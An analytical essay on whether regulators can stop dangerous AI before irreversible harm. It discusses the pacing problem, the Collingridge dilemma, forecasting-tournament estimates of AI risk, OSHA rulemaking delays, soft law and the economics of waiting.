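# Will regulators stop dangerous AI in time? The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

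## What does "regulators will catch it in time" claim, and who relies on it?

Most societies rely on regulators and courts to keep dangerous technologies in check, and some people put the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) near zero because they expect these bodies to step in before AI does serious harm. Critics cite two ideas from the study of technology. The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the laws and agencies meant to govern it. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that people can still change a technology early on, when they do not know its harms, but find it hard to change by the time they do.

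A regulator is an agency with legal power over an industry, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which supervises medicines and medical devices. Before any harm occurs, regulators can set standards, inspect, issue licences, and bar companies from selling a product until they have accepted evidence that it is safe. The nearest equivalent for AI is pre-deployment testing, in which developers or outside evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. After a harm, regulators can fine a company or revoke its licence, and courts can enforce liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. There is also soft law, which consists of standards, codes and pledges that guide conduct but that courts can't enforce.

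The tools that work after the event are useful only if enough of society is left to use them, so the meaning of "catastrophe" matters here. Some forecasters use the word for the death of at least a tenth of humanity. "Existential catastrophe" is stricter. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues define it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as human extinction, or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or population below one million, for at least a million years. Both kinds of catastrophe are irreversible harm, meaning damage that no later rule, payment or repair can undo.

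### The claim and its steps

The claim is that public authorities will bring dangerous AI under control before it does irreversible harm. Several things have to go right for that:

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. Someone proves it well enough to convince the people who must act.
3. Someone has the power to act, and uses it.
4. The action works.
5. All of this happens before the irreversible harm.

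The claim supports a near-zero estimate because the chance of catastrophe is the chance that a dangerous situation arises multiplied by the chance that the response to it fails. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of becoming dangerous can still put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, but only if they give the response a 99.8% chance of success. If they give it a 90% chance, their estimate rises to 5%.

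The near-zero version requires very high confidence in every step. If noticing, proof, use of power, effectiveness and timing each had an independent 90% chance of success, all five would succeed 59% of the time. To reach 99.8% overall, each would need about 99.96%. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the steps are not independent and authorities may get several tries. A small accident, for example, can alert them before a large one. But then the argument depends on the small accident coming first and leaving enough time to act before the large one.

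### Slow diffusion

The most developed case that regulators will have time is *AI as Normal Technology*, written by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing AI methods, which can happen suddenly, from building products and from diffusion, the spread of those products through firms, habits and laws. They argue that diffusion takes decades. Electric dynamos made little difference to productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around them. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use took up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

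Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where errors can be fatal. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and most of these used statistical techniques that were decades old. One of their examples, a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, shows why caution is useful. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

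Regulation enforces many of these speed limits, and this part of the argument is the closest to the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the FDA and to the European Union's AI Act, which puts strict requirements on high-risk uses. They think the self-driving company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. They write that as AI enters new high-stakes areas, "we can and must regulate them". Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within the hour. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading. This is a fair example of regulators reacting to automation, but they acted only after the crash, and the delay was tolerable because prices recovered.

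"Can and must" is also weaker than "will". Narayanan and Kapoor present slow diffusion as the median outcome, without estimating its probability, and they exclude military AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they reject extinction probabilities of any size. They argue that forecasters have neither a comparable class of past events nor a theory to calculate from. Citing them in support of a near-zero figure therefore misrepresents their view.

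Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in government varies with the occasion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank audience, Narayanan asked how prepared we are for catastrophic risks and answered: "We have work to do but we're on track." The two are less optimistic in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which describes a US federal government hampered by veto points that have accumulated over decades. They have yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as auditing and transparency. They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. A later guide in AI as Normal Technology adds that policymakers "will have to react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts", but does not predict that they will.

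They also concede that the diffusion argument has a limit, because an attacker who wants to misuse AI does not have to wait for hospitals and factories to reorganise. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, thought their work, if correct, dispels worst-case predictions about how fast the problems will come. That seems right for harms that grow with ordinary use, such as bad medical predictions or lost jobs, but it does not apply to harms that a few people could cause with a capable model, or that a model could cause while still inside the laboratory that built it.

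### Sleepwalk bias

Another argument for the claim is that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. The philosopher Stefan Schubert named this tendency "sleepwalk bias" in 2016. Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to avert revolution. Later writers predicted that the world would run out of resources, or that computers would fail on a large scale at the start of 2000. On Schubert's reading, people acted in each case and the prediction failed.

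He suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will change it. The second is that many predictions are meant as warnings, where the speaker means "this will happen unless we act" but leaves off the condition, partly because an unconditional prediction gets more attention. If people who worry about AI make the same mistake, their estimates are too high.

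People who use this argument might claim more for it than Schubert does. He offers it as one consideration that others could outweigh, and he does not deny that societies sometimes sleepwalk. He also warns against relaxing because of it, since an optimistic prediction can defeat itself too. Critics have replied by citing climate change, the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries, all of which people saw coming. Nobody has drawn a representative sample of past warnings and counted how many came true, so any estimate of the bias's size, or even its direction, depends on which examples come to mind. The year-2000 bug was also an unusually easy case, because everyone knew the date and the defect, and every firm had its own reasons to fix its machines. Schubert recommends judging case by case whether people could observe the danger in time and had the means to act, as in the steps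 above.

### Existing law

A blunter view is that governments already have all the power they need. On 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump posted, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-regulate". At the time, the safety bills before Congress lacked the votes to advance.

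Neither man quite made the claim. Johnson was relying on the companies rather than their regulators. Trump's remark was about having power, which is half of one step. It leaves open whether anyone will use that power, and on what evidence. Trump had also called the danger a "hoax", and a government that holds this view has no reason to use its powers.

A more careful version of the claim covers only particular industries. Narayanan and Kapoor note that aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage adoption, and could do so because they can penalise companies that fall short. This works where an agency already watches the activity closely, but no single agency does that for a general-purpose model, which the same company sells to programmers, biologists and schoolchildren.

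### What low-risk forecasters actually say

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, give some idea of how much actual low estimates of AI risk depend on the claim. One of them, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

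The claim appears among the reasons the teams wrote down. In one team, the optimists mostly thought that regulation and control would develop if AI became a risk. A member of another team imagined that the countries where most AI researchers want to live would pass laws steering them towards safer work. Others answered that regulation would fail, or that fast progress would leave no time for it. But regulation was a minor theme, and the teams argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive soon enough and whether it would have any plausible way of killing nearly everyone.

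The follow-up study examined the reasons more closely. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and their colleagues had 11 "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" participants read, argue and forecast together. The median skeptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the medians don't show how common either view is. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, was published in 2025.

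The skeptics also expected powerful AI. Their median chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Something else must explain their low risk estimate, and Rosenberg and colleagues list four main areas of disagreement: how soon AI will become far more capable than people, how often it will have goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it will be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

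On the last of these, the skeptics expected developers and governments to put guardrails in place as AI became more powerful. A participant with the alias James compared humanity to an immune system because people react when an AI does something bad. A bad event by 2030 would therefore not by itself raise James's estimate. James also described a "warning paradox", in which the low forecast depended partly on other people's high ones, because worried researchers do the work that makes AI safe. This can hold only while enough people remain worried. The skeptics' list also includes the claim that governments are usually effective at regulation. The only supporting quotation is from a moderator of the study, who said that regulators had slowed down self-driving cars.

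The concerned group replied that efforts to control nuclear weapons and climate change had not done enough, that competition pushes companies to be less cautious, and that rules tend to come after incidents. A participant with the alias Riley wrote, "Regulation usually happens years after the first problems arise."

Yet expected regulation affected the concerned group's forecasts more than this suggests. Six of its members lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of the six gave policy responses as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention had made a slowdown in AI research more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after concluding that the EU and the US would probably adopt some rules that meaningfully reduce risk. The study also asked participants how the answers to particular questions would change their forecasts. If the answer to a question about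 AI regulation were yes, all 11 concerned participants would lower their estimates, as would six of the 11 skeptics. The other five skeptics would not change theirs, which may be because they already count on regulation or because their estimates rest on something else.

At least one skeptic, Blake (also an alias), clearly belonged to that last kind. Blake's forecast was about one in a thousand. In a recorded call, Blake said that current safeguards did not look sufficient, could not say whether anyone would invent better ones in time, and guessed that the effort would be "haphazard and partially effective". Wesley, from the concerned group, could not see how one in a thousand followed from that. The moderator suggested an explanation that does not depend on regulators: Blake was allowing for a vast number of unforeseen futures, in most of which humans survive. Blake thought this might be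 fair.

Eight of the 11 skeptics would have raised their estimates after a series of escalating "warning shots" from AI, and two would have lowered them. More of them would probably have sided with James if they had been confident that accidents prompt an effective response.

The skeptics' near-zero figure also depends on how strictly catastrophe is defined. Their median was 0.12% for existential catastrophe, but 1% for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. Part of that gap reflects the difficulty of killing people in remote places, or the hope that survivors would recover, and not any expectation that governments would prevent the disaster. The skeptics also gave a 30% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, compared with 40% in the concerned group.

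### The record on AI progress

We can't yet check the forecasters' predictions for 2100, but we can check some of their nearer ones. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's superforecasters may not be the same people who took part in the tournament, and not every group of forecasters did badly. Epoch AI's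 *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a different survey, in which the median forecast for the best score on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. That survey's worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Superforecasters who misjudged the speed of AI may still be right about governments, since they earned their reputation on political questions. I expect them to be better at judging whether a parliament will pass a law than when a model will win a medal. But the claim is that regulators will act before dangerous AI arrives, so anyone who misjudges the speed of AI also misjudges how much time regulators have.

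In the 2023 study, the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. Suppose it takes twenty years to get from the first credible warning of a harm to a rule that effectively controls it. This response lag would leave about four centuries to spare by the skeptics' date but use up nearly all the time before the concerned group's.

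## What is the pacing problem, and is law really slower than technology?

The twenty-year lag in that comparison was only an assumption. Scholars of law and technology have tried to explain why such lags arise, and a few researchers have measured parts of them.

### Where the idea comes from

Lawyers have complained of falling behind technology since the age of the railways. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, found the same image of law losing a race in writing about railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet. She thought the image contained an insight but was misleading, because it treats law and technology as if each had a measurable stage of progress. She argued that problems start when a technology lets people do something new. The new activity may need its own law, or it may be unclear how an existing rule applies, as when a Tennessee court had to decide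 whether a divorcing couple's frozen embryos were children or property. An existing rule may also cover too much or too little, or may have lost its purpose. Some American states, for example, let cattle roam unless farmers fenced them out, which made less sense once barbed wire made fences cheap.

For claims about catastrophe, the most important problem is a missing law. A court can decide the status of an embryo after a couple starts arguing over it, but a safety rule can prevent harm only if it is already in place.

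Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". He mostly welcomed this difference in speed. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, treated it as a danger and used "the pacing problem" as their subtitle. They also claimed that oversight has become slower.

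The two claims need different evidence. Writers on the pacing problem usually support the first claim with growth curves such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. These curves measure components, so we can't use them to measure how fast any particular danger grows. Researchers have tested the second claim, which is about institutions.

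### Where the time goes

Getting from a credible warning to a rule that works involves six steps that take time: noticing the danger, proving it, passing a law, writing the detailed rules, defending them in court and enforcing them. US workplace safety is a well-documented example. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the standards, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described how it does so in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012).

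A warning from a scientist or an injured worker has no legal effect until an authority notices it. How soon that happens depends on how closely the authority watches. Federal mine inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, but OSHA is responsible for more than eight million worksites and often learns of hazards from petitions and outside research.

OSHA must then assess the risk and show that employers in each affected industry have the technology to control it and can afford to do so. Its staff generally need an employer's permission to visit a worksite for this purpose. If they survey an industry instead, designing the survey and getting White House budget office approval takes at least a year.

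When an agency lacks the necessary power, the legislature has to grant it. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, Thierer (2022) points out that technology bills tend to rank low among Congress's priorities. By the time legislators begin to understand one problem, a more pressing one has often drawn their attention away.

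Statutes usually leave the details to agencies. A US agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, considers them and publishes a final version. OSHA also holds public hearings, where a judge may let companies and unions cross-examine witnesses. The White House reviews OSHA's significant drafts before the agency publishes them.

Anyone the rule harms can then challenge it in court. After OSHA lost two cases over benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, it took seven years to issue a permanent standard. Experts and officials told GAO that such defeats had also made the agency apprehensive about setting new standards.

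Finally, employers have to comply. OSHA's "lockout/tagout" standard requires devices that stop heavy machinery from starting while someone is cleaning or repairing it. OSHA began work on the standard in 1977 and published it in 1989. OSHA credits it with a 55% fall in machinery deaths at ten steel producers between 1990 and 1997. That drop is good evidence that the standard worked and that people died while OSHA was writing it.

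### The arithmetic

The response lag, L, is the sum of these six delays, counting any overlap only once. T is the time from the first credible warning to irreversible harm. Regulators will stop a given harm in time only if L is less than T.

Suppose the use of a technology doubles every year, and a rule takes effect seven years after a warning. By then, use is 2⁷, or 128, times what it was at the time of the warning.

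That sounds like proof that law must lose, but it leaves out how large the technology has to be before it does irreversible harm. If the warning comes at size W, the harm becomes irreversible at size H, and the technology doubles every d years, then

T = d × log₂(H/W).

If a technology doubles in size every year and a rule takes effect seven years after the warning, the rule arrives in time only if the warning comes before the technology reaches 1/128 of its dangerous size.

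This result depends on steady growth. If the technology doubles every two years, it grows only about elevenfold during the lag. If it saturates its market after doubling three times, it grows only eightfold.

It also depends on harm growing with use, which is roughly true of exhaust fumes but not of a harm that one person could do with one copy of a product. In that case, T doesn't depend on the number of users and could be short even if the technology spreads slowly.

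The timing of the warning probably matters most. Suppose the harm becomes irreversible ten years after launch, and a rule takes seven years to follow a credible warning. A warning in year two produces a rule in year nine, with a year to spare. With the same technology and legal system, a warning in year four produces a rule in year eleven, a year too late. Part of the Collingridge dilemma is that credible warnings tend to come late.

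### How long rules take

GAO reviewed 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months, so the seven years in the example is realistic for this agency. The shortest took 15 months and the longest took 19 years. The last stage, from proposal to final rule, took an average of three years and three months, so most of the time passed before the public saw a draft.

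These figures leave out part of the response lag. GAO measured from when OSHA first announced that it was working on a standard to when it published the final rule. That excludes the time it took to notice the hazard beforehand and the time taken by lawsuits and compliance afterward. OSHA completed the fastest standard on GAO's list, an update to its exposure limits for a large group of chemicals, in under 15 months, but a court later threw out the whole standard. If the lag runs until a rule effectively controls the harm, publishing that standard did not end it.

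Testimony in 2012 to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, described workers' deaths during the wait for an OSHA rule. Federal accident investigators had recommended the rule to prevent combustible dust explosions. Two years later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. Three years after that, iron dust killed five more people in Gallatin, Tennessee. OSHA still had not issued the rule at the time of the testimony.

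OSHA is a slow agency, though, so its average is a poor guide to regulators in general. *GAO Chief*, an article in the trade magazine EHS Today, reported that OSHA takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a standard, and that the gap with some other agencies is even larger.

OSHA can also move faster when Congress or the courts set a deadline. Nine of the 58 standards had one, and these took 55 months on average, against about 100 for the rest. A technology that doubles every year would grow about 24-fold before a rule that took 55 months, and about 320-fold before one that took 100. Some of the difference in speed may come from which standards received deadlines, and Congress exempted at least three of the nine from certain procedures, so a deadline alone might not save that much time.

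### Has rulemaking ossified?

Many American legal scholars believe that rulemaking has become much harder since the 1970s. McGarity (1992) gave the standard account of this "ossification" in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. He argued that presidents and Congress kept requiring more analysis, while judges began to take a "hard look" at agencies' reasoning. Agencies responded by spending years protecting each rule against lawsuits, or by avoiding formal rules altogether. If McGarity is right, regulation is getting slower, which makes the pacing problem worse.

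Yackee and Yackee (2012) tested this in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* by matching rules that the US Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990 with 2,718 final rules. The department regulates many areas, including national parks, endangered species, grazing and mining. The researchers then compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in.

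| | Up to 1975 | From 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Finished within about 200 days of proposal | 80% | 40% |
| Finished within one year of proposal | 90% | 65% |

The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period. Rules took longer, but it still finished about 90% of them within two years. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for serious, widespread ossification was "mixed and relatively weak". *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), their earlier study of all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, reached a similar conclusion. They admit that they could not count the rules that officials never proposed for fear of a fight.

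Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had timed the wrong part of the process and studied the wrong rules. Courts throw out a final rule if the proposal did not foreshadow it, so agencies do most of the work before they publish anything. In a study of 90 EPA rules that Pierce cites, the stage before the proposal averaged four years and the stage after it averaged a year and a half. He also says that ossification affects only contested, high-stakes rules. The government issues about a hundred of these a year, too few to stand out in a large sample of ordinary rules.

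Both points seem right to me, but Pierce overstates the first when he uses the EPA figures to suggest that most of the Interior Department's rules really took six to eight years. By his own account, ordinary rules are quick. He also concedes that nobody has systematically studied a large sample of high-stakes rules. His evidence on those is mostly case studies, plus an old count showing that the EPA had met only 17% of 328 Clean Air Act deadlines. Some evidence on contested rules points the other way. A review in Jotwell cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

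The sceptics have a good case that rulemaking did not slow down after 1980. OSHA's standards took an average of 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, with no clear trend. But the arithmetic above depends on how long a rule takes, not on whether rules used to be faster. A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe would probably be expensive and contested, so Pierce's slow cases are a better guide to how long it would take than the average rule about parks or hunting.

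### Is speed the real problem?

Some critics say the gap is smaller than it looks because general law already covers new products. Bennett Moses retells a joke by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. The case needed no such law because property and contract law already applied. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the same argument about AI. It argues that since the printing press, new technologies have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established firms and discourages experiments, when the common law, which judges develop case by case, could have handled the problem.

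Workplace safety law offers some support. OSHA has no standard on holiday shopping crowds, but in 2009 it was still able to cite a large retailer under the general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, although it did so after a crowd had crushed a worker to death.

General law can also protect the wrong people. In 1842 a Massachusetts court held that railway workers had accepted the risks of their jobs and so could not sue their employers for certain injuries. Power brakes and automatic couplers later put the companies in the best position to prevent accidents, but the old doctrine gave them little reason to buy the equipment. In 1890 only 17% of new American freight cars had train brakes. Congress had to intervene with a statute in 1893.

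Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, add that an AI system can change after release and that its risks depend on its use. The same chatbot might be harmless in customer service but dangerous when it gives medical advice. They conclude that AI needs its own rules.

A different objection is that slowness protects people from bad rules, which are worth taking time to avoid because they can last for decades. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but the courts would not let agencies exempt trivial risks, and Congress did not fix the law until 1996. Thierer cites a Deloitte survey in which 68% of federal regulations had never been updated.

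This is a good reason for patience about food additives. It is a much weaker reason when waiting risks irreversible harm, because Congress can repeal a law, as it did with the 1958 ban after 38 years. A slow process also doesn't reliably produce a good rule.

The objection I find most persuasive is that many delays are political choices. An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 coal miners in 1968, and Congress passed a mine safety law the next year. The Bureau of Mines, which had typically proposed three or four rules a year, proposed 21 in 1971. During the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve found old statutes that let them act without the usual procedures or court review. When OSHA finished an ergonomics rule in 2000, after eight years of work, Congress cancelled it, a problem that a faster agency would not have solved.

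Fairfield goes further in *Runaway Technology* and says that "Law can keep up." These cases support the more limited claim that governments can respond much faster when they want to. But in both of the fast cases, a disaster had already happened or was under way. A fast response that starts that late helps only if the first disaster is small enough to recover from.

### Soft law as a remedy

If formal law is too slow, one answer is to rely more on soft law, such as standards and codes of conduct. Gary Marchant, an editor of the 2011 volume, argues for this in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Soft law is quick to write and easy to drop if it fails, and it can apply across borders. Some people insisted around 2006 that only formal law could govern nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, but fifteen years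 later the US still had no law specific to it.

Thierer also favours soft law, but calls it a "second-best option" that works alongside product recalls, lawsuits and other legal remedies.

One objection to soft law is that it cannot compel anyone. Marchant and a colleague catalogued 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. According to Currie and colleagues, the worst penalty a professional association can usually impose is expulsion or a damaged reputation, which rarely deters companies when a lot of money is at stake.

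Marchant answers that others can compel compliance with voluntary standards. Leading journals refuse to publish stem-cell research that breaks agreed standards, and scientists need to publish. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a code, and courts can hold it liable for the resulting damage. Carmakers may follow voluntary guidelines on self-driving vehicles to avoid stricter formal rules. But that last incentive works only if companies believe the government would otherwise act, so it can't replace a government that is unwilling or unable to act.

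Marchant also concedes that guidelines work best when following them benefits the company, and that some AI guidelines would cost companies money. Soft law can save most of the time spent on three of the six delays, legislating, rule-writing and lawsuits, but people still have to notice the danger and agree that it is real, and enforcement becomes harder. A quickly written code doesn't end the response lag if companies can ignore it.

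Thierer makes an exception for the most serious dangers. He thinks some technologies require immediate formal regulation, perhaps even prohibition, and that "existential risks" need more urgent attention from regulators than other concerns do.

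## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and is there a way out of it?

Even a parliament that could pass any law overnight, and so had no pacing problem, would need to know which law to pass. If it waited to find out, the technology might by then be too expensive to change. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

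Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. He thought these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. The information problem is that a young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

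Collingridge's main example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the effects on social life. By the time Collingridge was writing, these effects were obvious, but changing the car had become very hard.

A faster legislature could ease the pacing problem by shortening the response lag, which starts at the first credible warning, but it would not solve the Collingridge dilemma, because the warning would come no earlier. If a product does permanent damage 14 years after launch and the first credible evidence appears in year 15, even an immediate response is too late to prevent the damage. By contrast, faster rulemaking might have saved lives in the combustible dust explosions in American factories, because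 investigators had already recommended a rule.

Thierer has called the dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem that puts more stress on its social causes. That description overlooks this difference, and also that even a fast legislature may decide against a remedy because it costs too much by the time the warning comes.

### How entrenchment builds up

Collingridge argues that technologies become entrenched because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. A car engine needs a particular fuel, the fuel needs refineries and filling stations, and people choose homes and jobs assuming they can drive between them. Even if everybody wanted to replace the car, they would have to replace much else too.

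*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, emphasises the groups that form around a technology and defend it because they have an interest in its survival. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone. By the time regulators want to act, the people who benefit have organised.

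Collingridge also described how planners can entrench a technology by trying to be careful. He called this the "hedging circle", and his example was electricity. Planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast high growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers use more electricity because it is plentiful, and the forecast seems to have been right. Smaller plants or energy efficiency then look riskier, although nobody has properly tried them.

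Competition between firms or countries makes this worse. As Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's argument, rivals can become so sure of what the future looks like that they compete only to build the best version of it and stop exploring alternatives. Society could then have nothing else to switch to, even if every rival were careful about safety. Experts can also narrow the choice, since the organisations that commission their work often want a particular answer. In the case of lead, which Collingridge studied, one dominant scientist's findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

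Collingridge thought people could recognise in advance which technologies were bound to become inflexible. These technologies take a long time to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US Space Shuttle. His remedy relies on engineers being able to see these features in a design without knowing what will go wrong.

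### Correctable decisions

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to solve the information problem with better predictions. In his view, people making decisions about new technology usually can't list the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, and concluded that people should organise their decisions so that they can find and fix mistakes.

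A correctable decision (Collingridge's word was "corrigible") is one whose errors people can find early and undo cheaply. For example, an electricity company that expects demand to grow by 1,000 megawatts could build one large power station over ten years or ten small ones, one a year. If demand stops growing in year three, a company building small stations has finished three and can stop. A company building the large one has a third of a power station, which it can't use, so it has a strong incentive to believe that demand will recover.

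The small stations have several of the qualities that Collingridge recommended. The company could switch to another technology in year four. Each station is cheap to change because it ties up little money, and a mistake does little damage before the company discovers it. Collingridge also wanted people to keep monitoring a technology for errors as long as it is in use, even after it is entrenched, and to let critics from outside the industry take part.

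Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive. Ten small power stations, for example, will probably produce more expensive electricity than one large one. Croy objects that developers can't spend their whole budget on finding and fixing errors, and can't decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the errors will be. An engineer in 1908 who wanted to make the car correctable would have needed to estimate the cost of monitoring air pollution, when nobody had the means to do it or a reason to try. Speed also sometimes matters more than flexibility, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

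Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. This seems right for comparing designs. For example, people can tell without a forecast that ten small power stations are easier to abandon than one large one. But Croy is right that some prediction is necessary to decide how much extra a power company should pay for the small ones.

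People can often predict some of a new technology's effects. Croy points out that the electric car was a new technology in 1990, but people could foresee its effects far better than they could foresee those of the car in 1908. When little is known, he recommends developing several alternatives and making sure that some, rather than all, are correctable.

### When one error is irreversible

The remedy relies on trial and error, so it only works if people can survive and repair their errors. Monitoring is of little use if the first thing it detects is permanent damage. Decisions that could lead to irreversible harm are among the hardest to correct, and Collingridge advised avoiding decisions that people can't take in small steps.

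Dividing a decision into steps helps only if the early steps are safe and reveal something about the later ones. A city can try a new bus system on one route, but a laboratory can't safely try out a contagious virus on one street, because it could spread and do as much harm as a full release. Sometimes each step is harmless and uninformative until the last. A fishery, for example, can yield good catches every year until the stock collapses.

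Refusing a technology can also cause permanent losses, since patients who die waiting for a drug don't benefit when it arrives. When both choices risk a permanent loss, people have to compare how large and how likely the losses are, and Collingridge's rule doesn't include a way to do that. A harm on the scale of human extinction is usually far worse than the harm from a delay, but people still need some reason to think that the chance of extinction is more than negligible. So his remedy still requires some prediction here, though less of it, because a rough idea of the worst outcome is enough to show that a decision belongs in this group.

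### The value of waiting

Economists have approached the same problem using probabilities, which Collingridge distrusted. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if people expect to learn more about the effects of a development they can't undo, waiting has value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful. If it is, and people are still using it in the second period, it does damage of 80 in that period. Benefits in both periods count equally.

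If society adopts the technology now and can't withdraw it, the expected result is

10 + 10 − (0.2 × 80) = 4.

This is better than nothing, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours adoption. But suppose that society could instead wait for one period, find out for certain whether the technology is harmful, and then adopt it only if it is safe. The expected result is

0.8 × 10 = 8.

Waiting gives up the benefit of 10 in the first period and an expected benefit of 2 in the second, but avoids expected damage of 16. Postponing the technology was therefore better than adopting it immediately, even though it was worth adopting.

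The answer changes if society can withdraw the technology without loss before it does any damage. Early adoption then brings 10 in the first period and an expected 8 in the second, or 18 in total. The answer also changes if society can learn about the technology only by using it. A society that waits then learns nothing. Adopting in the second period would still bring 10 − 16 = −6, so it never adopts and gets nothing.

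| | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent adoption, harm discoverable by waiting | 4 | 8 |
| Permanent adoption, harm discoverable only through use | 4 | 0 |
| Reversible adoption, harm discoverable by waiting | 18 | 8 |
| Reversible adoption, harm discoverable only through use | 18 | 0 |

Waiting is the better choice in only one of the four cases, and in that case only if the research is good enough at identifying harmful technologies. If the research would miss half of them, waiting is worth only 1, and adopting immediately is better.

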